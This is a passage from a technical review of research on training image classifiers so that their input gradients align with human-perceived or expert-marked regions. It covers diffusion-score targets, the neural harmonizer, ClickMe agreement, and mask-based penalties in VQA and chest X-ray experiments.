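The penalty is 0 when the gradient is parallel to the image. For the linear model above, it is 46 × 13.25 − 1 = 608.5. Shrinking the gradient to a tenth of its size reduces the penalty to 6.1 without bringing the gradient's direction closer to the image's. Etmann and colleagues recognised that a network trained this way might become robust because its gradients were small, regardless of what they looked like.

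### Targets for every class

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, wanted to train for aligned gradients without any help from robust networks. They therefore ruled out robust teachers, including the kind that Chan and colleagues used. Their loss compares gradients with targets for all the classes, not only the correct one:

loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (1 − cosine(gradient for class y, target for class y))

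The sum runs over the classes, so a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog has ten target maps, including one that shows how to make it look more like a horse. The loss has no term for the size of the gradients, and the network never trains on perturbed images.

Three of their four kinds of target start from a representative image r of the class and subtract the current image x. The target r − x then points from the current image towards the representative. Ganz and colleagues chose r in these ways:

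- One image: an arbitrary training photograph of the class, the same one for every x.
- Class mean: the average of all the training photographs in the class.
- Nearest neighbour: the photograph of the class with the smallest pixel distance from x, out of a limited sample.

The remaining kind of target comes from a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. To choose each step, the model estimates the score function (unrelated to agreement scores), which is the gradient of the log-density of the images and gives the direction in which an image becomes more probable. A class-conditional model can also estimate the direction in which the image becomes more probable as a picture of a given class, such as a horse.

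Bayes' rule connects these two directions to a classifier. If p(y|x) is the probability of class y given image x, then

log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) − log p(x) + log p(y)

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears when we differentiate with respect to x:

gradient of log p(y|x) = gradient of log p(x|y) − gradient of log p(x)

The left side is the input gradient of an ideal classifier, and the right side is the class-conditional score function minus the unconditional one. The subtraction removes changes that would make the frog photograph a more typical picture in general and leaves those that would make it more like a horse.

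To illustrate the subtraction, suppose each image has one pixel and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The pixel's value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for class A and on −1 for class B.

| Pixel value | Score function for A | Unconditional score function | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.04 | 0.04 |

When the pixel is at 0, halfway between the classes, raising it makes class A much more likely. At 2, the pixel is above its typical value for class A, so the score function for A is negative. Raising the pixel would still make an ideal classifier slightly more certain of A, and the difference is correctly positive.

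Applying the formula to real photographs requires approximation. Diffusion models estimate score functions for noisy images, while a classifier receives clean ones, so the method assumes that moderate noise leaves the class probabilities roughly unchanged. Too much noise leaves the target with little relation to the photograph, but the two score functions are almost identical when there is too little, and their difference looks meaningless. Ganz and colleagues chose medium noise levels, and therefore the target, partly by how the maps looked. The formula also gives the gradient of a log-probability, whereas their loss uses the gradients of logits, which can point in a different direction.

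The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The attacks come from the AutoAttack suite, so these results are more reliable than results from PGD alone.

| Training method | Unaltered images | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One image | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Class mean | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
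| Difference of score functions | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

All four kinds of target made the networks far more robust than standard training did, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 to 15 points. Networks trained with the diffusion targets came within about 5 points of ℓ2 adversarial training under the ℓ2 attack and beat it under the ℓ∞ attack.

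### Does the target need to be meaningful?

One arbitrary photograph per class did about as well as the class mean. Under the ℓ2 attack, the arbitrary photograph achieved 84% of the gain from the diffusion targets. The nearest neighbour, which Ganz and colleagues selected separately for each photograph, did slightly worse than either.

A very simple classifier would match all three of these targets perfectly. It would score each class by its representative's squared pixel distance from the image:

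score = −½ Σ (rᵢ − xᵢ)²

The gradient of this score is exactly r − x. Training towards such targets therefore pushes a network to compare photographs with templates, pixel by pixel. This could explain some of the robustness, because a perturbation of length 0.5 can change the distance to any template by at most 0.5. But people don't recognise a frog this way, and the target maps don't look much like a human explanation either. Ganz and colleagues describe a ghosting effect, which occurs because each map is one photograph subtracted from another. The diffusion maps, by contrast, concentrate on the object.

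A control with scrambled targets, such as a fixed noise pattern for each class or a photograph of the wrong class, would have helped. If either had worked as well as the arbitrary photograph, the template's content would hardly matter.

In contrast, the choice of target mattered a great deal for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. Under the ℓ2 attack, one-image targets raised their accuracy only from 0.87% to 15.47%, while diffusion targets raised it to 61.02%, well above the 42.99% from ℓ2 adversarial training. The arbitrary photograph therefore gave only about a quarter of the gain from diffusion targets.

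The diffusion targets also raised the transformer's accuracy on unaltered images, from 80.51% to 85.75%. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the extra constraint prevents a flexible network from overfitting a small dataset. The diffusion model may also have passed on information about the classes that the transformer had not learned from the labels, which would create the same ambiguity as with a robust teacher.

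The results on STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, fit either explanation. Under an ℓ2 attack, the diffusion targets gave 65.96% accuracy, the class mean 58.90%, and ℓ2 adversarial training 46.04%. Adversarial training is known to need a lot of data. The class mean did well without a diffusion model, so a powerful teacher can't be the whole explanation.

### When many gradients are equally good

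Ganz and colleagues write that no quantitative measure of perceptual alignment existed, and that many gradients are equally well aligned because there are countless ways to make an image look more like a given class. They therefore checked their networks by eye, modifying test images towards a chosen class as earlier researchers had done.

The claim about measures is a little too strong, since Etmann and colleagues had already published one. However, their formula measures how closely a gradient resembles the original photograph, which doesn't answer Ganz and colleagues' question because a gradient that turns a frog into a horse should differ from the frog.

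The lack of a measure of alignment weakens one of their main results. They found that networks trained with a larger λ were more robust, and that the altered images looked more like the target classes. They concluded that alignment and robustness are highly correlated, but they measured only robustness and judged alignment by looking at the pictures.

If many gradients are equally good, agreement with one target is also an unreliable measure of quality. Suppose either adding antlers or slimming the legs makes a horse look more like a deer. A network whose gradient adds antlers could have a cosine of 0 with a target that slims the legs, though a person might find both convincing. The review in which two people highlighted different occurrences of "superb" showed the same problem.

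A single target can still be useful for training, because the network only needs to learn one of the good answers. Evaluation would be fairer with several acceptable targets and credit for matching any of them. A low score against a single target may only mean that the network found a different way to change the image.

### Changes that no photograph contains

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose an explanation for aligned gradients and a way to measure them. Their explanation starts from the data manifold, the tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrangements that photographs occupy. Most of the other arrangements look like static. An on-manifold change turns one plausible photograph into another, while an off-manifold change produces an image that could not plausibly be a photograph.

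A toy dataset that Ganz and colleagues used shows why this matters. All its points lie close to a few centres along the line x₂ = 2x₁, and the centres alternate between two classes. Consider the neighbouring centres (10, 20) and (−10, −20), and two possible classifiers that decide by the sign of S:

Model 1: S = x₁ + 2x₂

Model 2: S = 5x₁

On the line, both models give the same score, 5x₁, so no amount of data from the line can distinguish them. But Model 1's gradient, (1, 2), runs along the line, while 80% of the squared length of Model 2's gradient, (5, 0), is perpendicular to it. At the point (10, 20), an attacker needs a perturbation of length 22.4 to change Model 1's answer but only 10 to change Model 2's.

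Ganz and colleagues attacked small neural networks on this dataset with perturbations of up to 15. An ordinary network and one trained with nearest-neighbour targets both classified every unaltered point correctly. Under attack, accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 75.5% for the one trained with targets.

Srinivas and colleagues proved a general version of the relationship between the gradient's direction and robustness. Add a little random noise to an image and split it into its on-manifold and off-manifold parts. They compare two quantities:

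off-manifold sensitivity = (mean squared output change from the off-manifold part) / (mean squared output change from all the noise)

off-manifold share of the gradient = (squared length of its off-manifold part) / (squared length of the whole gradient)

As the noise shrinks to 0, the two become equal. Both are 0 for Model 1 and 0.8 for Model 2. A model that ignores small off-manifold changes must therefore have a gradient that points towards other plausible images.

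Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training produces this, even though its penalties treat all directions alike, because the classification loss treats them differently. If we penalise the squared length of Model 2's gradient, training can reduce it from 25 to 5 by turning Model 2 into Model 1, without changing any predictions on the data. Reducing it further would shrink the scores on the data and make the predictions less confident. Removing the off-manifold part therefore raises the classification loss the least. They do not prove that this holds for deep networks.

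### Signal and distractor

A gradient can stay on the manifold and still highlight features that are irrelevant to the label. For example, changing a clear sky to a cloudy one gives another plausible photograph but may have no bearing on whether it shows a cat or a dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of the label. They prove that the best possible classifier has a gradient of 0 on the distractor. They hypothesize that people see gradients as aligned if and only if the gradients highlight the signal alone.

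To test whether robust networks ignore distractors, they added the letter A to MNIST digits and put noise on either the letter or the digit. The ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in the adversarially trained network.

The hypothesis assumes that people would mark whatever is informative about the label, but often they wouldn't. In the pneumonia data from the first section, the hospital's metal token predicts the label, so by this definition it is part of the signal. The gradient of the best classifier for that dataset could highlight the token, and a radiologist would object to that.

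Some datasets have no distractor. If photographs of animals are mixed with pictures of deep space, the background also predicts the class. Srinivas and colleagues accept that even the best classifier's gradient would then be uninterpretable, in the sense that it could highlight the entire image.

### Scoring gradients against the score function

Nobody has the best possible classifier for photographs, so Srinivas and colleagues used a diffusion model as a substitute. The model includes a denoiser, which estimates what an image looks like without its noise, and this gives the score function directly:

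score function = (denoised image − image) / σ²

Here σ is the noise level. If σ = 0.5 and the denoiser lowers a pixel from 0.6 to 0.5, the value for that pixel is −0.1 / 0.5² = −0.4.

They compared this map with the network's gradient using Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which passes two images through AlexNet, an early image classifier, and compares the activations they produce. Its developers tested such comparisons against people's judgements. In one task, people saw an image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version that looked more like the original.

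Srinivas and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several robustness methods and gradually increased the strength of each. The methods gave a similar pattern, which they divide into three regimes:

| Regime | Response to off-manifold changes | Response to on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Similarity to the score function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak robustness | Strong | Strong | High | Low |
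| Bayes-aligned robustness | Weak | Strong | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Weak | Falls steeply | Lower again |

The similarity also peaked and then declined on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. On full-size ImageNet, tested with existing robust networks, it only rose. The peak limits the conclusion Ganz and colleagues drew from varying λ, since alignment can increase with robustness only up to a point. The peak also fits the bird experiment, in which light adversarial training gave the best boxes.

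The choice of score function is a weakness in the measure. Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients with the class-conditional score function without subtracting the unconditional one. In the one-pixel example, the class-conditional score at 2 is −1, while the ideal classifier's gradient is 0.04, so the two have opposite signs. Srinivas and colleagues call the score function a proxy and justify it on the grounds that both maps lie on the same manifold, but two maps on the same manifold can point in different directions.

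The proxy also conflicts with their own theory. A score function covers everything that would make a photograph more typical, including the sky and the grass. The theory says the best classifier's gradient should be 0 on such distractors, so a network could lose similarity by ignoring them.

LPIPS adds further uncertainty because it was designed for photographs, and its link to human perception rests on people's judgements of them. A measure that predicts which distorted photograph people prefer won't necessarily predict which gradient they find more meaningful. LPIPS also uses a third network, AlexNet, to compare the outputs of two others. Gradients have negative values, so they must be rescaled before AlexNet can process them, and the result may look like coloured static or a faint outline.

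### Do more generative networks match ClickMe better?

If closeness to a generative model made gradients more human-like, then networks with more generative training should agree better with human maps. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, from May 2026, provides some evidence on this. It uses joint energy-based models, in which one set of logits serves two purposes. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities as usual, and the sum of their exponentials indicates how probable the image itself is:

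log p(x) = log Σ exp(logit of class y) + constant

The gradient of log p(x) is the model's score function. Differentiating the formula shows that this gradient is the average of the class logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Training such a network to model images therefore shapes the same gradients that appear in its salience maps.

The researchers trained 11 networks with different mixtures of the two goals, set by a weight α that ranged from 0 (classification alone) to 1 (image modelling alone). They then computed the Spearman correlation between each network's salience maps and the ClickMe maps, and divided it by the agreement between people.

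Adding some generative training increased agreement with ClickMe, which was highest at α = 0.3, but adding more reduced it. The maps were diffuse and fragmented at α = 0. At 0.3 they concentrated on parts of the object that players had also marked, and at higher values they became less focused again.

The network at α = 1 does poorly because it was trained without labels, so it never learned what distinguishes a dog from a cat. The decline between 0.3 and 1 is more informative, since those networks still learned to classify. The paper's admittedly untested explanation is that ClickMe players look for features that separate one category from another. This matches the Bayes derivation, in which the classifier's gradient leaves out whatever only makes an image more typical in general.

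The salience maps differ from ordinary input gradients, however. To save computation, the ImageNet networks were trained on compressed codes from a pretrained autoencoder instead of pixels. The autoencoder's decoder translated the gradients back into pixels, so the maps partly reflect how the decoder renders images. All 11 networks shared the same decoder, which makes comparisons among them fairer than comparisons with other networks. The results also come from only two training runs per setting.

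The same networks were tested on the human judgements of distorted patches that LPIPS's developers had used. The network whose internal activations best predicted which patches look alike to people had an α of about 0.6, while the one whose salience maps best matched what people marked had an α of 0.3. This is another reason not to treat a high LPIPS similarity as a substitute for agreement with human maps.

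The study varied how the networks were trained but did not measure how close each gradient was to the true score function of photographs. A more direct test would be to compute the difference-of-scores maps that Ganz and colleagues used as targets and the class-conditional maps that Srinivas and colleagues used, then compare both with the human maps in ClickMe. If neither matched the human maps better than a spot in the centre of the image does, there would be little reason to expect a better match from a network trained towards them.

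## What changes when networks are trained to match human-drawn maps?

Target maps from robust networks, photographs and diffusion models do not separate evidence that people would accept from evidence they would reject. A radiologist can reject the metal token on a chest X-ray as evidence, even though it helps to predict the diagnosis. Researchers have trained networks on human-drawn maps partly in the hope that the networks will stop using such shortcuts.

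The loss itself raises agreement with the maps, so better evidence comes from outcomes it doesn't measure, such as accuracy on data where a shortcut from the training data no longer works, or decisions about an unfamiliar kind of image.

### Marking what to ignore

Ross and colleagues used the following loss:

loss = classification loss + λ₁ × Σ Aᵢgᵢ² + λ₂ × Σ (weights)²

Here Aᵢ is 1 if an annotator marked input i as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and g is the gradient of the log-probabilities summed over all classes. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights.

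The main image test was Decoy MNIST, which adds a 4 × 4 grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. In the training images, the shade of the square identifies the digit, falling in steps of 25 from 255 for a 0 to 30 for a 9. In the test images, the shade is random. A small network scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same architecture trained and tested on ordinary MNIST. Penalising gradients on the squares brought test accuracy back to the ordinary level. This is a real change in behaviour, because the penalty applies to gradients at training images, while the test measures predictions without the shortcut.

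A second experiment used 5 × 5 images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Without a penalty, networks always learned the corner rule. When penalized for using the corners, they learned the top-row rule. The switch required annotations on about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training batch included some annotated images.

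In both experiments, the researchers knew where the shortcut was. Ross and colleagues also tried a version that needs no annotator. They trained one network, marked the inputs where its gradients were largest as irrelevant, and trained a second network with that mask. On Decoy MNIST, the second network recovered the ordinary accuracy. A person would still have to decide which network relied on the better inputs.

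With two classes, the penalty disappears when the network gives both classes equal probability, however sensitive the network is to a marked input there. This is because the penalized gradient, that of log p + log(1 − p), equals (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits, which is 0 at p = 0.5.

### Accuracy and human agreement on ImageNet

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared the gradients of 84 ImageNet networks with ClickMe maps. For each image, they computed the Spearman correlation between the network's map and the players' average map, then divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the average maps of two halves of the players.

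The best network, DenseNet121, reached only 38% of this ceiling, or a correlation of about 0.25. The maps of more accurate networks matched human maps less closely. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but its agreement was 22%, the same as for BagNet33, which had an accuracy of only 63%. The trade-off remained when Fel and colleagues shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16, so pixel-level noise in the gradients can't fully explain it.

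Only 42 of the 84 networks had gradients that matched people's maps better than the average of all ClickMe maps did. That average is brightest near the centre and ignores the content of any particular image. Much of the trade-off therefore occurs among networks whose gradients match people's maps about as well as this fixed map does.

Fel and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks may have learned useful features that people don't use. They consider it equally likely that these networks rely on shortcuts in ImageNet, whose labels contain errors.

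### The neural harmonizer

To improve agreement without losing accuracy, Fel and colleagues developed a training method called the neural harmonizer. For each training image with a ClickMe map, it does the following:

1. It computes the network's input gradient.
2. It makes a series of smaller copies of both maps, blurring them before each reduction.
3. It standardises every copy by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.
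4. It replaces negative values with 0.
5. It adds up the distances between the two maps at all sizes.

The total, multiplied by a constant, joins the classification loss and a standard penalty on large weights.

The smaller copies allow for imprecise painting, since marks on neighbouring pixels can merge when the map shrinks. Standardising prevents the network from reducing the distance by shrinking its gradient. In the earlier six-pixel example, after standardising, the target is about 1.41 at both marked pixels, and the absolute gradient is 1.30 at both and 0.13 at the third pixel. The distance between the full-size maps is 0.21, and it remains 0.21 if the gradient shrinks to a tenth of its original size.

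The fourth step concentrates the loss on the brightest regions, so weak sensitivity to the background adds nothing to the loss as long as that sensitivity stays below the map's average. The published formula keeps the gradient's sign, which raises the distance in the example to 1.56 because the strong negative value at the second marked pixel becomes 0.

Fel and colleagues trained VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer (ViT) with this loss. The ViT's agreement on validation images rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its classification accuracy rose by 4 points. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly. EfficientNetB0's agreement also rose, but its accuracy hardly improved.

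The loss was designed to raise agreement with the human maps, but accuracy also rose. The maps may not account for all of that gain. Fel and colleagues checked that their training recipe without the maps reproduced the published accuracy of ResNet50 and VGG16, but they describe no such check for the ViT. They also didn't run a control with scrambled targets. Ganz and colleagues' transformer gained accuracy from diffusion targets, so transformers may benefit from constraints on their gradients even when the targets don't come from people.

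The training hardly changed the same ViT's attention rollout maps, which combine attention weights across layers to estimate how much each part of the image contributes. These maps correlated with ClickMe at 0.393 for the ordinary ViT and 0.38 for the harmonised one. Fel and colleagues conclude that training changed how the network uses information, not where it directs attention. Someone who examined only the attention maps would probably conclude that the training had no effect.

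### Recognising partly hidden animals

Fel and colleagues also tested whether harmonised networks make decisions more like people's. They took 200 photographs that had Clicktionary maps, half of them showing animals, and hid everything except the parts the maps marked as most important, showing from 1% to 100% of the important pixels. The 199 participants saw each picture for 400 milliseconds and had to decide within 550 milliseconds whether it contained an animal. Networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more pixels became visible.

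Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones again resembled people less. BagNet33 matched people most closely. The harmonised ViT was an exception to this pattern because it had both high accuracy and a human-like curve, although its loss contained no human decisions.

The test does not use the ClickMe maps from training, but it is not entirely independent of what they show. Clicktionary maps determined which pixels were visible, and the two games produce similar maps. A network trained to be sensitive to a dog's face should do well when it can see only the face. The test would be harder to pass if the visible parts were chosen without human maps, because the network would lose this advantage.

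Across networks, the three measures of human-likeness agreed less well when Fel and colleagues left out the harmonised models:

| Measures compared | Correlation without harmonised networks | With harmonised networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ClickMe and Clicktionary | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ClickMe and partly hidden images | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Clicktionary and partly hidden images | 0.21 (not significant) | 0.53 |

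A few networks that score highly on every measure can raise a correlation considerably. Fel and colleagues see the increase as evidence that harmonising improved both where networks find important features and how they use them. That interpretation is reasonable for the harmonised networks, but for ordinary networks, agreement with Clicktionary maps predicted human-like decisions poorly, even though those maps determined what was visible in the test.

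### What happened to the trade-off in newer networks

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* revisited the trade-off in 2025 with hundreds of networks from a public library. About 30% of them classified ImageNet photographs as accurately as people, and four did better. Agreement with ClickMe's human-drawn maps rose with accuracy up to an adversarially trained Wide ResNet50 and fell after it, so the trade-off applies only to networks more accurate than that one.

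An adversarially trained ResNet50 had the highest agreement. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), also links robustness to human-like explanations, in networks whose output can never change faster than their input. Robust training may therefore provide some of the same benefit without human maps, though training on human maps raised agreement much further in the harmonised ViT.

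The 2025 paper also reports that harmonised networks respond to adversarial attacks in a more human-like way and better predict the activity of neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects. These results depend less on the training maps than the animal test does, because neither outcome is a salience map or uses one to select what the network sees. The group that created ClickMe also developed the harmonizer and co-wrote this paper, so independent replication would be valuable.

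It is unclear whether the trade-off holds for the most accurate networks of 2025 and 2026. The superhuman networks in the 2025 paper belong to the EVA family, whose EVA-02 dates from 2023. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, from May 2026, used Fel and colleagues' scoring method but varied the training objective of its own networks instead of testing the latest classifiers. Agreement peaked at a mixed objective, which suggests that it depends on how a network learns and not just on how accurate the network is.

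### Steering gradients with gaze

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, shaped gradients through the perturbations used in adversarial training. Instead of setting a fixed limit on the perturbations, they charged a different price at each pixel. For a small perturbation δ, the increase in loss minus the price is

Σ gᵢδᵢ − Σ δᵢ² / (4εwᵢ)

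Here g is the gradient of the loss, ε sets the strength and wᵢ is larger where experts looked less. The expression is greatest when δᵢ = 2εwᵢgᵢ, where it equals ε × Σ wᵢgᵢ². Training on the perturbed images therefore has roughly the same effect as penalising squared gradients where experts didn't look. This penalty resembles Ross and colleagues' but uses graded weights instead of a yes/no mask.

Gong and colleagues made the weights negative where gaze was strongest. With gaze scaled from 0 to 1, a pixel that nobody looked at has a weight of 0.5 and the most viewed pixel has a weight of −0.5. At the most viewed pixel, the perturbation lowers the loss, and a larger gradient there lowers it more. Training therefore favors greater sensitivity to that pixel.

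They tested the method on photographs of birds with gaze maps from experts who had identified the species:

| Strength ε | Overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each map | Classification accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33.42% | 67.58% |
| 0.5 | 38.74% | 66.56% |
| 1 | 42.63% | 66.65% |
| 5 | 50.62% | 64.99% |

Random pixels would overlap by about 5%. The ordinary network already did much better because its map covered the bird's body, while experts often concentrated on the head or another small part. Training moved the gradients towards the gaze maps. However, the training aimed to increase overlap, and accuracy, the independent measure, fell by 2.6 points. A test on birds in unusual surroundings would have been more informative.

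Gong and colleagues also used synthetic images with known distinguishing features. Ordinary gradients highlighted 44% of the relevant pixels, and 16% of the pixels they highlighted were relevant. Training with target maps raised these figures to 67% and 28%. But another version of their adversarial training, which encouraged sparse gradients and used no target maps, reached 66% and 31%, so most of the improvement on this measure didn't require target maps. The maps helped on a stricter score that separated the distinguishing features from the rest of the object.

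### How the loss fills a box

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained networks with boxes, which are cheaper to draw than outlines, and compared four losses. Suppose a row of six pixels contains an animal at pixels 3 and 4, and the box covers pixels 2 to 5. The table scores three possible salience maps:

| Loss | Only the animal | The whole box | The whole image |
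| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy (higher energy inside is better) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Absolute difference (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Cross-entropy inside the box (lower is better) | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Squared values outside the box (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The absolute difference is the same for a map of just the animal as for a map of the whole image, because both differ from the box at two pixels. It therefore pushes the network to highlight the grass inside the box. The cross-entropy loss does too, and it doesn't depend on the map outside the box. Any map that stays inside the box minimizes the energy loss. It also minimizes the penalty for highlighting outside the box, which Rao and colleagues adapted from Ross and colleagues.

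On two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO, the energy loss gave the highest energy scores, and the absolute difference gave the highest overlap with the boxes. Unsurprisingly, each loss did best on the measure closest to it. For a fairer comparison, Rao and colleagues used detailed object outlines not used in training to measure how much of the energy inside each box fell on the object itself. The energy loss did better than the absolute difference for every type of network and setting. Enlarging the training boxes by up to 50% hardly affected results with the energy loss, but made results with the absolute difference markedly worse.

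Annotating just 25 photographs with boxes, 1% of the VOC training set, raised energy inside the boxes by up to 23 points for B-cos networks, which produce an explanation as part of their calculation. The F1 score, a measure of classification performance, fell by only 0.3 points. Ordinary networks were harder to guide using maps of their input pixels. The best energy score for a standard ResNet-50 was 55.8%, with an F1 score of 69.0%, compared with 71.7% and 79.4% for a B-cos network.

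Networks with better maps usually classified photographs somewhat less well. Rao and colleagues point out that the test photographs resembled the training photographs, so background clues were still useful. For example, if bicycles usually appear with people, a network that ignores the people loses evidence that a bicycle is present.

### Training towards the wrong regions

Even when accuracy on shifted data improves, the human maps may not be the cause. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested whether they were in visual question answering (VQA), where a network answers questions about photographs. If the usual answer to "How many?" in training is "two", a network can often be right without using the photograph. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this reliance on common answers by making each answer's frequency differ between training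 and testing.

Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved accuracy on this dataset by training networks to use the regions that people considered relevant. Both use the gradient of an answer's probability with respect to each region's features. HINT penalises the network if it ranks regions differently from human attention maps. SCR penalises it if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one.

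Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human cues with inverted ones, which marked the irrelevant regions as important, and with random ones. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test set, averaged over five runs:

| Cues used in training | HINT | SCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

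Training with inverted cues, which mark the wrong regions, preserved practically the whole gain. Noack and colleagues' scrambled targets had preserved much of the robustness gain in some tests. The differences between types of cue weren't statistically significant, and networks trained with human cues and those trained with other cues were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to the extra loss making the network forget which answers are common in training. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Forgetting helps when the test set has different common answers. On VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same, both methods lowered accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues also removed the maps and added a loss that pushed the score of every possible answer, correct or not, towards 0. Applying this loss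 to 1% of the data gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CPv2.

Human cues had some effect on the gradients. Networks trained with them were more likely to depend on relevant regions than networks trained with the other cues. But even with HINT, for 70% of the correct answers, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant. The gain in accuracy came from something other than this small improvement in the maps.

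Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that this kind of evaluation is unfair to the methods. The networks receive only features that another system has extracted from the photograph, and these often misrepresent what is there. Even if a person marks the dog correctly, that doesn't help if the features for that region contain no information about a dog. Reich and Schultz report that the methods can be much more effective when the relevant information is present. This is a good reason not to dismiss human cues for VQA, but it doesn't change the explanation for the original gains, which random cues reproduced.

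### Better overlap without better diagnoses

Viviano and colleagues asked whether a network generalises better if its gradients move into the region that experts marked. In the pneumonia task described earlier, GradMask achieved the best overlap with that region, but its AUC was at chance level. When they measured influence by covering parts of the image instead of using gradients, the gain in overlap disappeared, and both GradMask and the ordinary network scored 0.08.

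They also trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two sources. In the training set, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one source, and in the test set 90% came from the other. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the sources differed visibly. The table shows averages over ten runs:

| Training method | AUC | Overlap between gradient and mask |
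| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Matching internal activations with and without the background | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Shuffling the pixels outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Shuffling the pixels outside the mask gave the highest average AUC without improving the overlap, though its results varied widely between runs. When the two sources were equally represented in each class, GradMask still raised the overlap, from 0.48 to 0.55, but AUC barely changed (0.93 to 0.94). So a better map can accompany better generalisation, but neither reliably indicates the other.

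Ross and colleagues' penalty may have done poorly partly because the gradient it penalises vanishes where the network is undecided. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits, which doesn't have to vanish there. But some methods were also much harder to tune than others.

The results may even overstate how well the methods work, because Viviano and colleagues chose the settings using validation images with the same reversed correlation as the test images. A hospital usually wouldn't know how its future patients will differ. For such cases, Ross and colleagues suggest increasing λ₁ until the classification loss and the gradient penalty are about the same size.

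### When the shortcut is known

Mask-based training works best when researchers know what the shortcut is and the mask excludes it. Viviano and colleagues confirmed this with synthetic images that contained one or two crosses. A box in one of the bottom corners indicated the correct answer in training and the wrong one in testing. The ordinary network's AUC was 0, meaning it ranked every pair of images in the wrong order. Penalising gradients outside the crosses stopped the networks from relying on the box, though training was unstable and they never reached the best possible performance. Unlike in the X-ray tasks, networks with better overlap also had higher AUC.

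The shortcut in the pneumonia task was the angle of the X-ray, which changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso. A box around the diseased part of a lung couldn't exclude that shortcut, so the negative result on this task doesn't show that masks are useless.

Rao and colleagues report a more realistic success on Waterbirds-100, a dataset made by placing birds on new backgrounds. In the training images, all waterbirds are on water and all landbirds are on land. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. They supplied boxes around the birds for 1% of the training images. In one experiment, they guided networks towards the birds and tested whether they could identify the type of bird. In another, they guided networks towards the area outside the same boxes and tested whether they could identify the background.

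The most revealing test images are waterbirds on land:

| Training | Correct about the bird | Correct about the background | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No boxes | 43.4% | 56.6% | 100.0% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 62.8% | 118.9% |
| Absolute difference | 51.1% | 58.8% | 109.9% |

Birds and backgrounds always match in the training set, so both experiments use effectively the same training labels. When a waterbird appears on land, a network's prediction can match the bird or the background but not both, so its accuracies on the two must add up to 100%. If the boxes had only regularised the network, as the random cues did in VQA, both experiments should have produced similar networks and a sum close to 100%. With the energy loss, the sum was 118.9% because the boxes pushed the networks in opposite directions, depending on whether the researchers marked the inside or outside of the box as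 relevant. The evidence for the absolute difference loss is weaker because its accuracies varied by up to 5 points over four runs.

The networks guided towards birds still misclassified almost 44% of the waterbirds on land, possibly because the boxes also contain some background and the energy loss doesn't penalise a network for relying on it.

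## Does a matching gradient show what the model relies on?

Rao and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment used the network's predictions to test the effect of training with boxes, whereas an agreement score is computed only from the gradient. A gradient that covers the bird doesn't prove that the network is using the bird, because for one common kind of gradient, the map can change completely while every prediction stays the same.

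### Changing the gradient but not the predictions

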